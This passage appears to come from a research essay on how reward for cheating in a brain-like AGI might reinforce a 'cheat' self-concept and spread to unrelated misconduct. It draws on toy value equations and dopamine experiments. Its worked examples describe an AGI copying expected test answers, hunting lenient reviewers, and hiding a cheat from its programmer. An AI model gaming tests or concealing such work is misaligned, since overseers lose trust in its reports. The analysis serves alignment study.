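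A liking for being a cheat could work in the same way. Suppose a programmer locks the test file, so that an AGI can get an unearned pass only by spending hours reading old review comments to find a lenient reviewer. This work is dull and brings no immediate reward, so an AGI that had only learned to like the copying trick would have little reason to start. But an AGI that liked being an agent who always finds a way around the rules could find each step attractive, because each step would show that it was that kind of agent.

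A disliked self-concept can stop a plan, but only if it comes to mind. Before the AGI in the earlier example receives any reward for cheating, its weights on the trick, the unearned pass and the self-concept S are 0.4, 0 and −0.5. If it thinks about the trick without thinking about itself, the thought has a value of 0.4. If S is half active, the value is 0.15, which is still positive, so the AGI keeps thinking about the trick. If S is fully active, the value is −0.1 and the AGI drops the idea. The weights are the same in each case, so the decision depends on how much the AGI is thinking about what kind of agent it is.

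Byrnes describes a similar conflict in people. Someone may like the thought of being a person who gets into an ice-cold shower, and fully intend to do it, but find that they can't when they get there. The smoker with the bag has the opposite problem, since he finds the cigarette attractive but not the thought of himself smoking it.

The difference should matter most for long plans. Byrnes says that when you notice yourself wanting something, the thought of yourself wanting it becomes very active. If that thought is unpleasant, the planning becomes unpleasant too, and you tend to stop. If it is pleasant, you can keep planning, including how to manage your own attention. So an AGI that liked a trick but disliked being a cheat might cheat mainly in short bursts, because a long scheme would give it many chances to notice what it was doing. An AGI that liked being a cheat could continue a long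 scheme even after noticing that it was cheating.

The self-concept influences behavior without fully controlling it. Byrnes points to participants in a 2020 study by Martin who reported, after extensive meditation, that they had no sense of agency and felt as if life was unfolding on its own. Many were still energetically writing books or pursuing tenure, so their other motivations evidently kept working without an Active Self. A valued trait concept is likewise only one of many influences on a decision, though it can settle a close one like the cake order.

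### Some hard cases

Suppose an AGI copies the expected answers but never thinks of this as cheating. It calls this "reading the requirements closely", because the tests were in the project folder and define what the function has to do. S is inactive and gets no credit, although another trait, such as "I am thorough", might. This AGI would keep copying answers as eagerly as one that liked being a cheat, but it would have no reason to hide what it did. It would leave the file access in its logs, describe its method if asked, and become no more willing to mislead people about other things.

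If a programmer then explained that this was cheating, the effect would depend on how the AGI already felt about cheats and copying. In Byrnes's model, value flows in both directions between concepts that regularly bring each other to mind. If the AGI already disliked cheats, copying would lose some of its appeal. If it had no feelings about cheats but had received many rewards for copying, the explanation alone could move some of the value of copying to the idea of being a cheat, a self-concept that the rewards had not reinforced.

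"I am good at finding loopholes" is a trait concept too, but it describes a skill. A security tester can enjoy being good at this without ever deceiving anyone. An AGI that valued this skill in itself would look for flaws in test suites, contracts and tax rules. You could distinguish it from an AGI that valued being a cheat by offering a way to report a flaw without exploiting it. Reporting should appeal to the loophole finder, which enjoys finding flaws, but it has no appeal for an AGI that wants to be a cheat. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because if the AGI's concepts of a loophole finder and a cheat share most of their parts, reinforcing the value of one will also raise the value of the other.

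The effect of a reward is harder to predict when the AGI is acting a role. For example, a programmer might ask it to play a cheating student to test some exam software. The AGI copies the answers, the software doesn't notice, and the AGI gets a reward. Byrnes argues that people under hypnosis obey because of the everyday motivation to follow someone they admire and trust. The AGI might similarly be thinking mostly about doing what the programmer asked, and that motivation would then get much of the credit. But if the concept "being a cheat" was active, it would get some credit too, even though the AGI was pretending, unless its world-model has a separate concept for playing a cheat.

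One test is to end the role-play and see whether the AGI still cheats. If it copies answers again, the trick itself could have gained value, so, as before, misleading someone in an ordinary conversation would be better evidence that the trait did. If only the role gained value, the AGI should cheat when someone asks it to play the part again and behave normally the rest of the time.

Finally, an AGI could have a detailed model of its body and abilities but no concept of its own character. If it controlled a robot, it might know how far its arm reaches, how long its battery lasts and which files it can open. A reward for cheating could then add value to the thought "I can open that file", but the AGI would have no concept of itself as a cheater for the reward to reinforce. You could test for this by asking the AGI to predict its own behavior. Such an AGI should be good at predicting whether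 it could open a test file, but much worse at predicting whether it would in a situation unlike any it remembered. Any spillover from the reward should be limited to acts that involve the same trick or passing a test without earning it.

An AGI without a self-concept might soon form one. If its world-model predicts other people partly by their characters, it already has concepts like "honest" and "cheat", and it also has to predict the AGI's own behavior. After the AGI has cheated a few times, "I cheat when I get stuck" would make those predictions more accurate, so the world-model could learn it without any reward. The next reward for cheating could then reinforce that trait concept.

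## Architectural features that decide which concepts take credit

An AGI can have the concept "I am someone who cheats" without a reward for cheating giving that concept value. Byrnes's rule credits whatever thought is active, but it doesn't specify which parts of the thought reach the value function, how long they count as active or how much each counts. Programmers would have to decide these things when they built the system. Evolution has already fixed them in brains, so experiments on animals and people offer some guidance. But those experiments all dealt with simpler things, such as tastes, movements, faces and buttons, and none measured how much credit a self-concept takes.

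### What the value function receives

A value function can credit only the concepts it receives as inputs. Byrnes points out that a Thought Assessor may get signals from just one part of the world-model. An assessor that received signals only from the visual cortex could credit only things the animal saw, which is equivalent to assuming with 100 percent certainty that nothing else could help predict the outcome.

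Rats seem to have restrictions like this. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water and set off a light and a noise whenever the rats drank. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The sick rats learned to avoid the flavor, while the shocked rats learned to avoid the light and noise, even though every rat had experienced all the cues together. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea might receive signals about taste but not about sights and sounds, and the assessor behind the fear of shocks might have the opposite connections.

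The rats' behavior also fits a weaker restriction, in which each assessor receives every cue but learns much more slowly from some of them. The update for each concept would then have its own learning rate:

Δwᵢ = αᵢδφᵢ

If the self-concept S doesn't reach the value function, its weight stays at zero however active it is. Even if the AGI thought of itself as a cheat throughout the task, being a cheat would gain no value. If S does reach the value function but its weight changes at a tenth of the normal rate, the first reward raises that weight by 0.005 instead of 0.05, which still makes an unrelated misdeed slightly more attractive.

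Byrnes gives two reasons for limiting an assessor's inputs: a good restriction speeds up learning, and a more accurate assessor doesn't necessarily make the whole system work better. Programmers might therefore deliberately withhold self-related inputs, but an AGI that copied the human arrangement would probably have them. The cake example works only if a person's self-concept affects how their brain evaluates a thought.

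### One error signal or many

So far, every concept has learned from the same error, δ. Neuroscientists long described dopamine neurons as broadcasting a single number like this. The anatomy seemed to fit, because one dopamine neuron can branch through about a cubic millimeter of the striatum, a region deep in the brain where much reward learning happens.

Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, started from that view when his collaborator Ben Engelhard brought him confusing recordings from 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Daw first advised him to fit the results to the standard reward prediction error. The mice had run down a virtual T-shaped maze while towers appeared on the left and right, and they got water for turning towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the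 angle of its view and others to towers on one side. When the water came, most of the neurons responded in much the same way.

Daw, Engelhard and their colleagues explained this pattern by giving each feature its own share of the value and its own share of the error:

δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢφᵢ(s′) − wᵢφᵢ(s)

N is the number of features, and the δᵢ sum to the ordinary δ. Before the reward, each neuron's response depends on its own feature, but r reaches all of them equally. One check compared towers on the leading side with towers on the trailing side. A tower on the leading side makes a correct choice more likely, so it should produce a larger error, and the neurons that responded to towers did respond more strongly to it. A purely visual response wouldn't show that difference.

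They also trained a neural network on the maze. Its individual errors varied with a wallpaper pattern that repeated every 43 centimeters and had nothing to do with the reward. This suggests that a feature can affect the error signals just by being part of the scene, though nobody has checked this in the mice.

Differences in how dopamine neurons respond change credit assignment only if their signals stay separate until they reach the connections that learn. Each concept then learns from its own δᵢ and no longer competes with the others. If the dopamine mixes first, each concept still learns from the total δ, and the earlier numbers still apply.

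In the cheat example, with a reward of 1 and three concepts, each concept would learn to predict a third of the reward. The trick (T) reaches that third quickly because it is fully active. The unearned pass (R) and the self-concept (S) are only half active, so they need twice the weight. S's weight grows by only 0.017 after the first reward, compared with 0.05 under a shared error. But T's predictions no longer reduce the error S learns from, and by the 28th repetition S's weight has passed 0.333, where it would have stopped under a shared error.

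| Architecture | Final weights on T, R, S | Different cheat | Misdeed sharing only S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared error | 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Shared error, S learns at a tenth of the normal rate | 0.784, 0.392, 0.039 | 0.216 | 0.020 |
| Shared error, S not an input | 0.800, 0.400, 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Separate errors | 0.333, 0.667, 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The trick has a value of 1 in every row, so you couldn't tell these four AGIs apart by watching them copy answers. Their values in the other columns differ a lot, and separate errors double the spillover.

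It isn't clear how separate the signals are in a real brain. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* shows in a simulated network that even a diffuse dopamine projection could carry many errors at once, but doesn't try to show that this happens in the brain. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine signals in one part of the striatum that are specific to a visual feature. That fits the account with separate features, although the signals might instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in vision and orienting.

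### Habits that need no value

Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to value. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in the tail (rear end) of the striatum. It rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, but barely responded to rewards, even ones larger or smaller than expected. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.

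That is how an action prediction error should behave. In its simplest form, the error after an action is

1 − (how strongly the system predicted that action in that situation)

If an AGI gets stuck and copies the answers after predicting that action with a strength of only 0.1, the action error is 0.9, whether or not the tests then pass.

Greenstreet and colleagues also used light to trigger dopamine release in this region. When they stimulated mice during a choice, the mice gradually became biased towards that choice. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they were stimulated. So the dopamine strengthened a link between a sound and a movement, apparently without making anything more attractive.

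A system that learned only in this way would repeat whatever it happened to do first. In simulations, it never learned the task alone, but it sped up learning when combined with an ordinary value-based system, which found the right movements for it to store. The mice seem to have done something similar. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and began to matter consistently once the mice were right more than about 65 percent of the time.

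An AGI with both systems might first copy answers because the copying had gained value, and later because it usually copied answers in that situation. If each act of copying closes a tenth of the gap between the habit's strength and 1, the habit reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions. None of this changes the weights on T, R or S. The habit links one action to one situation, so it wouldn't make the AGI look for a lenient reviewer or mislead anyone in conversation.

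Such a habit could last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite learned associations in the equivalent region of the primate brain that lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. An AGI with only a habit of copying answers could keep doing so for months after the rewards stopped, which might make it look committed to being a cheat.

The experiment involved only movements. But in Byrnes's model, thinking a thought is also an action. If action errors applied to thoughts, an AGI that called itself a cheat every time it copied answers could turn that thought into a habit. S would then be more active when the next reward arrived. This is speculative, and programmers could leave out the habit system.

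### How long a concept stays eligible

Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's TV show, when somebody punches him in the back. The pain triggers both credit assignment and a new thought about his back and whoever is behind him. If credit assignment happened first, the TV show would get the credit for the pain, and he would expect back pain whenever he thought about the show. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this by changing the thought first, though the show might still get a little of the credit.

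The same problem comes up when the grading script reports success. If the AGI's thought changes from "I'm copying the answers" to "I passed" in the fraction of a second before the credit arrives, the unearned pass gets more credit and the trick gets less. The new thought might instead be "I got away with it", which could make the self-concept more active than it was at any point during the copying.

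In the brain, the credit doesn't go only to what is active at that exact moment. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the dopamine that follows an unexpected reward strengthens inputs to the striatum that were active just before it. Reinforcement learning programs often do the same with an eligibility trace, a fading record of when each concept was last active. At every time step, the trace e of each concept fades by a factor κ, between 0 and 1, and the concept's current activity is added:

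eᵢ ← κeᵢ + φᵢ

The update then uses the trace in place of the activity:

Δwᵢ = αδeᵢ

Suppose traces halve every minute. The AGI copies the answers, with T briefly at 1. Three minutes later it writes a short note to the programmer about how the work went, which brings its self-concept briefly to 0.5. The reward arrives a minute after that. By then the trace of T has halved four times, to 0.0625, while the trace of S has halved once, to 0.25. S gets four times as much credit as the trick. (The result would be different if the AGI was still thinking about the copying while it wrote the note.)

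The brain uses different time windows for assigning credit. Nausea creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, but not to those from a few seconds or a few days earlier. Byrnes cites evidence that neurons in the insular cortex, which represents tastes, stay in a special chemical state for hours after firing, and he modifies his rule so that credit goes to whichever neurons are in that state. One of his readers described a brother who liked mushrooms until he ate some at a restaurant and got carsick on a winding mountain road later that day. He hated mushrooms from then on, even though the road had made him sick, because the taste was still eligible for credit.

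An AGI's designers could likewise give different concepts different time windows for receiving credit. If abstract concepts stayed eligible for longer than details like file names, delayed rewards would reinforce the self-concept more than the trick.

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*. They put motion sensors on mice in an open box and had a computer sort each mouse's movements into roughly 34 actions. Whenever a mouse performed one particular action, a laser activated its dopamine neurons for 0.6 seconds, which released about as much dopamine as an unexpected taste of sugar does. The experiment used 15 of these mice and 10 controls whose neurons didn't respond to the laser.

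After only 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice performed the chosen action more often, along with similar actions and actions that tended to come shortly before it. They performed very different actions less often. With more stimulations, they gradually narrowed down to the action that triggered the laser.

The early spread matches what the overlap formula predicts for actions that share features. The mice often performed the similar actions separately, and no dopamine followed, which would correct the mistaken credit and explain the later narrowing. The AGI in the cheat example never had that kind of experience, so repetition left its weights in the same 2 : 1 : 1 ratio.

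Tang and colleagues also found that action sequences the mice normally performed during a burst of dopamine, or up to 1.2 seconds before it, became more common, while those they normally performed afterwards did not. So a self-description that occurred to the AGI well after a reward would come too late for that reward to reinforce it, even if it was accurate.

In a second experiment, the laser came on only when a mouse performed two particular actions in order, regardless of the delay or other actions in between. Fourteen of the 15 mice learned to do this often enough to meet the researchers' standard. Mice that naturally left a long gap between the two actions learned more slowly. They focused on the final action first, and tended to improve suddenly once the gap fell below two to four seconds.

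The AGI does the copying before its final action, submitting the code. If it learned as the slow mice did, the first rewards would mainly reinforce submitting code, and the copying would get credit later. Byrnes's sandwich example suggests that an AGI that kept the whole plan in mind could credit the copying immediately. But if the plan were described as "I'm cheating my way through this", the self-concept would get credit too.

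### Attention when choosing and when learning

Two concepts can be present at the same time and get different amounts of attention. *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) studied this in 25 people. On each turn, participants chose one of three combinations of a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these categories mattered at a time. For example, the combination with the wrench might win points 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The rule changed every 25 turns, and participants had to work out the new one by trial and error.

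The researchers estimated attention from eye movements and from brain activity specific to faces, landmarks and tools. They then compared four models of the participants' choices. In the most successful one, attention affected both the choice and the learning:

V = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃

Δwᵢ = αδaᵢ

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares of attention that go to the three features. This model gave the best predictions for 21 of the 25 participants. It was also the only one of the four whose prediction errors matched activity in the striatum.

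These equations have the same form as the earlier ones, with attention in place of activity, but they also allow attention to shift between the choice and the result. To check this, Leong and colleagues measured attention in the first equation by where people looked before choosing, and in the second equation by where they looked during the half second that the result was on screen. This improved the predictions slightly.

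That shift could hide the credit that a self-concept receives. Suppose all three concepts are present throughout. While choosing what to do, the AGI hardly thinks about itself, and its attention to T, R and S is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). When the result arrives, it thinks about having cheated successfully, and its attention becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With α at 0.1 and an error of 1, the weights rise by 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The next time the AGI considers the trick, with its attention back at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the trick's value is 0.024 higher, and only a quarter of that increase comes from S. The value of a thought entirely about being a cheat has risen by 0.06. An observer who studied only the AGI's decisions to copy answers would badly underestimate how much it had come to like being a cheat.

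Value also attracts attention. Participants attended most to the category containing the most valuable feature on 61 percent of turns, and on 72 percent of the turns when their attention was most sharply focused. An AGI could get into a loop in which valuing the self-concept made it think about itself more, which gave the self-concept more credit. It's hard to say how strong such a loop would be. *Modulation of feature attention by reward prediction error explains value learning behavior*, a 2026 preprint, notes that researchers still haven't specified how prediction errors change attention.

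The AGI might also use attention to influence its own learning. People can't choose what gets credit, but Byrnes thinks they can affect it indirectly, just as he can make himself cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. An AGI that wanted to keep disliking cheats could deliberately think about leap years whenever a test result came in.

Leong and colleagues measured attention but didn't control it, so something else might have driven both the attention and the learning. They also studied attention to things people can look at, such as faces and tools, and nobody has a way to track how much attention a person pays to being a certain kind of person.

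### Credit for things that don't matter

Shahar, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations*, found that people don't fully ignore things that are irrelevant to the result when they learn from reward. The AGI's self-concept is irrelevant in this sense, because the grading script issues the same reward whatever the AGI thinks of itself. The self-concept might therefore still take some of the credit, even though a sensible learner might be expected to ignore it.

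The participants were 769 people aged 14 to 24. On each turn, they first chose between two abstract images. That choice led to one of two further pairs, and a choice from that pair could win play money. The images switched sides at random, and participants chose one by pressing the left or right key. The chance of winning depended only on the image, not on the key.

People still gave credit to the keys they pressed. When the same pair of images came up again, a win made people 37 percent more likely to repeat their choice of image if it was still on the same side, but only 21 percent more likely if it had moved. When a completely different pair came up, people were about 4 percent more likely to press the key that had just won. Practice didn't reduce any of these effects.

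A self-concept could therefore get credit even if it's irrelevant to the reward. However, a key's effect on a new pair of images was small, and people had to think about the keys to play, whereas an AGI can copy answers without thinking about itself.

Shahar and colleagues' comparison of models is also relevant to whether the brain uses one error or many. In the best model, the keys had their own values, learning rate and prediction error. Another model treated images and keys as features in a single sum with a shared error, much like the value function in the cheat example. It fitted far worse, even worse than a model that ignored the keys. This is some evidence for the last row of the table above, where separate errors give the self-concept more credit in the long run. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared only a few specific models, and the keys might have a separate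 system simply because they involve movement.

People who planned ahead more in this task were less influenced by the keys (correlation −0.32). Perhaps understanding the task better helps people work out what matters. A capable AGI would understand that its character doesn't affect the grading script, so it might give less credit to S. But the experiment couldn't show whether the planners had learned less about the keys or had kept what they learned from affecting their choices. In the second case, a capable AGI could have a highly valued self-concept that it normally overrode.

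A plan can fail because it was a bad plan or because the learner carried it out badly. In 2016, Samuel McDougle and colleagues investigated how the errors people sense in their own movements help them tell these two causes apart. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* also describes models by Therrien and colleagues in which people reinforce the variations they chose to make in a movement but not the random noise in their muscles. People with damage to the cerebellum behaved as though they attributed too much of the variation to noise, and learned more slowly.

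If an AGI makes a typing error while copying the answers and the tests fail, it could attribute the failure to the typing. With δ at −1, the trick would normally lose 0.1 and a half-active self-concept would lose 0.05. If nine-tenths of the blame goes to the typing, they lose only 0.01 and 0.005. So a run of clumsy, failed cheats might do little to discourage the AGI from cheating, although getting caught is harder to blame on a typing error.

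### Credit during recall

The AGI may think about the cheat again long after the tests have passed. Byrnes mentions in passing that credit assignment continues when people recall what happened. The self-concept is also more likely to be active then, especially if the AGI is telling someone about its work.

Apart from whatever value moves between successive thoughts, the AGI learns from recalling the cheat only if something good or bad happens while the memory is active. Suppose the programmer asks how the AGI finished so quickly, it explains the trick, and she laughs and gives the answer a good rating. If the memory activates (T, R, S) at (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the error is 0.5, the weights rise by 0.025, 0.025 and 0.05. S gains twice as much as T, the reverse of what happened during the original cheat.

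Punishment could go wrong in a similar way. If the programmer discovers the cheat a day later and reprimands the AGI for being dishonest, their conversation is mostly about what kind of agent it is, so the activities are (0.25, 0.25, 1). With an error of −1, S loses 0.1 but T loses only 0.025. A few such conversations could leave an AGI that hates being a cheat but still finds the test file tempting. Punishing it while it was copying the answers would reduce the appeal of the trick more.

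The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* (Moran, Keramati and colleagues, 2019), which studied people who act without knowing exactly what situation they are in and find out afterwards. The results support a theory in which the brain uses its model of the task to infer what must have happened, and that inference then guides simpler, habit-like learning from the reward. So people can assign credit to something they identified only after they acted. An AGI that thought it was "reading the requirements closely", but realized after the tests had passed that it had been cheating, might likewise credit the reward to "cheating".

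The participants were working out facts about a task, and the experiment didn't study pride or regret, so it falls well short of showing that people credit their character when they reminisce. Whether an AGI would feel anything like regret depends on its reward function.

### What if dopamine signals causes?

Much of this evidence depends on the assumption that dopamine carries something like δ, which Jeong and colleagues challenged in *Science* in 2022. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that gets a reward looks backwards and learns what tends to come before rewards. Dopamine then helps it learn what causes what. Temporal-difference learning instead works forwards, by estimating how much reward tends to follow each situation.

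Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught 30 mice that a certain odor led to water 75 percent of the time. Then they gave some of the mice extra water when there was no odor. Other mice got the same extra water, but a new odor always preceded it. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed the original odor.

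Mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original odor, and their dopamine response to it fell. Mice that got announced water kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell much less. This counts against ANCCR, because looking backwards from the rewards gives the same result for both groups. It also counts against a common forward-looking measure of contingency, the chance of reward with the odor minus the chance without it, which fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups.

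Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting. When water sometimes arrives without a cue, waiting is already fairly good, so the odor is less of an improvement. Suppose the odor is worth 0.75, waiting is worth nothing and γ is 0.9. The prediction error when the odor arrives is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If uncued water makes waiting worth 0.3, the error falls to 0.375. When a second odor precedes the extra water, most of that value goes to the second odor instead of to waiting.

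The explanation depends on how the mouse divides up time. Some versions of temporal-difference learning that Qian and colleagues tried made the wrong prediction, and the successful one needed a suitable representation of the gaps between trials. When the researchers trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning, the networks developed similar representations without anyone specifying them. This weakens the possible objection that a theory with so much freedom can fit almost anything.

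Other neuroscientists have mostly tried to repair the prediction-error theory. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues concede that the original theory is probably too simple, but argue that a modified version can handle the main problems, such as dopamine that climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on Qian and colleagues' results, concludes that the errors depend on what the animal thinks is happening. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024), Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues likewise found that when a task's rules changed, mice dropped the associations they had learned and reset their expectations, and their dopamine signals changed too.

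If the prediction error depends on what the AGI believes, an AGI that expected the grading script to pass almost anything would learn less from a successful cheat than one that expected to fail.

Evidence also suggests that dopamine isn't only about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later errors in predicting reward. Some dopamine may therefore help to train the world-model, in which case a burst of dopamine after a cheat could partly reflect the AGI learning that copying works, rather than learning to like it.

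Some of the experimental results would hold even if Jeong and colleagues turned out to be right. Tang and colleagues triggered dopamine directly and watched which actions increased, so their result doesn't depend on what dopamine normally signals. Neither does Shahar and colleagues' finding about the keys, which comes from people's choices. But if Jeong and colleagues are right, an AGI that copied the brain closely, instead of using temporal-difference learning, would assign credit for a cheat quite differently.

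Suppose the AGI has done 100 tasks. It cheated on 20 and passed them all, and it worked honestly on 80 and passed 64. A forward-looking learner would see a clear advantage to cheating, which led to a pass 100 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for honest work. A backward-looking learner would start from the 84 passes and find that the AGI had cheated before 24 percent of them, barely more than the 20 percent of all tasks on which it cheated. That learner would have little reason to connect cheating with passing. The credit given to the self-concept, S, would depend on when it came to mind. If the AGI thought of itself as a cheat only while cheating, S would have the same weak connection with passing as cheating does. If it thought of itself that way during every task, S would be equally common before passes and failures and would get no credit.

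## The argument that reward for a cheat reaches the self-concept

Byrnes opens *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* with a worry quoted from The Intrinsic Perspective, which compares the latest AI models to an animal whose evolved goal is to seem smarter than it is. If training selects for fooling people in this one way, the quoted writer asks, "does it not drag along, again quite subtly, other evil behavior?" In a brain-like AGI, the self-concept is an obvious way for this to happen. The argument has four premises:

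1. Concepts that are active when reward arrives gain value.
2. A self-aware AGI that cheats thinks of the act as its own and as cheating.
3. It is still thinking of the act that way when the reward arrives.
4. Once the self-concept has gained value, other conduct that fits it becomes more attractive.

If all four premises hold, a reward for copying test answers makes unrelated misconduct more attractive. Premise 1 is Byrnes's credit rule, and it holds as long as the reward is better than expected and the value function receives the self-concept as an input. The other three depend on what the AGI thinks about while it cheats and later.

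### Cheating without calling it cheating

Byrnes's account of deliberate action gives premise 2 some support. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he distinguishes a thought like "now solve for x" from a self-reflective one like "here I am, at the desk, solving for x". He thinks an action seems intentional when it starts with a self-reflective thought that has positive valence. So an AGI that copied the answers on purpose would probably have started with a thought like "I'm going to copy the answers".

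But that thought describes an act, and S is a trait, so to activate S the AGI also has to think that copying is cheating and that doing it shows what kind of agent it is. People can admit to cheating on an exam once without thinking of themselves as cheats.

Even the self-reflective thought may be missing, as with the smoker who took the cigarette from his dad's bag. An AGI could keep going back to the test file out of habit while thinking of itself as a careful worker. The reward would then add value to "I am careful".

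The AGI might also describe the act as clever or permitted. *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, a philosophy paper, argues that how people divide up the possibilities is part of the basis of their values and doesn't merely reflect them. If an AGI's world-model doesn't separate "efficient solution" from "exploiting the tests", a reward can't make it value exploiting the tests without also making it value efficient solutions. Even an AGI that has both concepts may avoid the unflattering one. The Thought Generator keeps thoughts with positive valence, so the AGI will tend to settle on "I'm reading the requirements closely" if that feels fine and "I'm cheating" feels bad.

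### What the AGI is thinking when the reward arrives

Premise 3 can fail even if the AGI knew it was cheating when it opened the file. Byrnes thinks that people in a flow state, fully absorbed in a task, have no self-reflective thoughts. An AGI absorbed in date formats might have none either. It might also be thinking only about the test results, and the experiments on attention suggest that a concept in the background gets little credit.

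Hiding the cheat would make premise 3 more plausible. An AGI that wants to avoid getting caught has to consider how its code looks, whether the programmer will read the logs and what she would conclude. While the tests run, it has reason to wonder whether the cheat will be discovered. These thoughts keep its attention on its own conduct until the reward arrives. An AGI that sees nothing wrong with copying the answers has no reason to think any of this. I therefore expect a secret cheat to reinforce S more than an open one, although some of the credit might go to the AGI's self-image instead.

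### From cheating to other misconduct

Premise 4 requires a link between cheating and whatever the AGI might do next. In the earlier example, S ended up with a weight of 0.333, and the thought of misleading someone gained 0.167 because it activated S at 0.5. If the thought of hurting someone activated S at only 0.1, it would gain 0.033, and if it didn't activate S at all, it would gain nothing. So an AGI could love being a cheat without becoming any more inclined to be cruel or to seize power.

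Language models can pick up links between traits from the human characters they learn to imitate. A brain-like AGI learns beliefs and desires separately, so reading about villains wouldn't automatically make it behave like them.

An AGI could still learn from reading how traits go together. It would predict novels and court reports better if it learned that people who cheat often lie too. But it would have to apply this pattern to itself, and its own history may be better evidence of its traits. If it has copied answers fifty times and never hurt anyone, its world-model would have little basis for predicting that it will be cruel. Many stories also include thieves who are loyal to their friends, so the AGI might link cheating with loyalty as well as with lying.

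The direction of the link matters too, because value passes from a later thought back to the one before it. If the AGI likes being a cheat, and thinking about cruelty reminds it of being a cheat, cruelty gains value. If thinking about being a cheat instead reminds it of cruelty, which it dislikes, being a cheat loses value. For example, if a thought that half activates S is worth 0.167 and the thought of cruelty that follows is worth −0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0.167 = −0.617, and the weight on S falls by 0.031. A strong link between cheating and cruelty could therefore make a kind AGI like cheating less.

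There is some evidence that reward can spread a trait it doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each output always shows the same amount of a trait, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an output shows, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if training favors outputs that show more of the trait. In a simulation, traits that correlated with high-quality actions became more common even though the reward didn't depend on them. A trait that none of the available actions showed couldn't change.

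They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with hints that were sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on getting the right answer. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When a quarter or fewer were correct, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end.

Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the model may only have learned that hints were useful. The equation also can't be used to predict which traits will spread, because ω has to be measured after the update. For the AGI, the equation neither supports nor weakens premise 4. Converting dates involves no cruelty, so a reward for cheating could make cruelty more common only if the update also changed how the AGI behaves elsewhere, which requires some link between cheating and cruelty.

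### If the AGI already dislikes cheats

Premise 4 doesn't require the AGI to like being a cheat, because a weaker dislike can be enough to change a decision. In the earlier example, S started at −0.5 and repeated rewards raised it to −0.217. Suppose that the thought of misleading the programmer half activates S, and that avoiding an awkward conversation by doing so is worth 0.2. Before the rewards, the thought is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the AGI drops it. Afterwards it is worth 0.2 − 0.108 = 0.092, so the AGI keeps it.

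Disliking the concept also makes the reward more surprising. With S at −0.5, the thought of the trick starts at 0.15, so the first error is 0.85. If S had started at zero, these values would have been 0.4 and 0.6. The first reward therefore raises S by 0.043 instead of 0.03.

A strong dislike of being a cheat can protect the AGI, though, by keeping S out of the thoughts that lead to reward. In this example, the AGI drops the plan if S is more than 0.8 active. If S started at −2, the limit would be 0.2. The AGI would then cheat only while barely thinking of itself as a cheat, so S would get little credit. An AGI that didn't mind being a cheat wouldn't keep S out of its thoughts this way. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in reinforcement learning, where a model's starting dispositions affect what training amplifies. Similarly,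 rewards for cheating could add most to S in AGIs that started out not minding being cheats.

A rewarded act can still become less attractive. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, Peli Grietzer gives the example of taking ketamine before studying math. The reward reinforced doing this, but Grietzer ended up disposed against it. Trying it had also changed what the world-model associated with it, and the new associations conflicted with an existing value. A comment in the same thread suggests that updates to predictions can "outpace" basic credit assignment.

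The same thing can happen with the cheat. After one reward, the weights on T, R and S are (0.485, 0.043, −0.458), and the trick's value has risen from 0.15 to 0.28. But suppose the AGI now realizes that the trick is a cheat, and S becomes fully active whenever it considers copying answers. The trick's value then falls to 0.05, less than before the reward.

### Rewarded honesty should spread too

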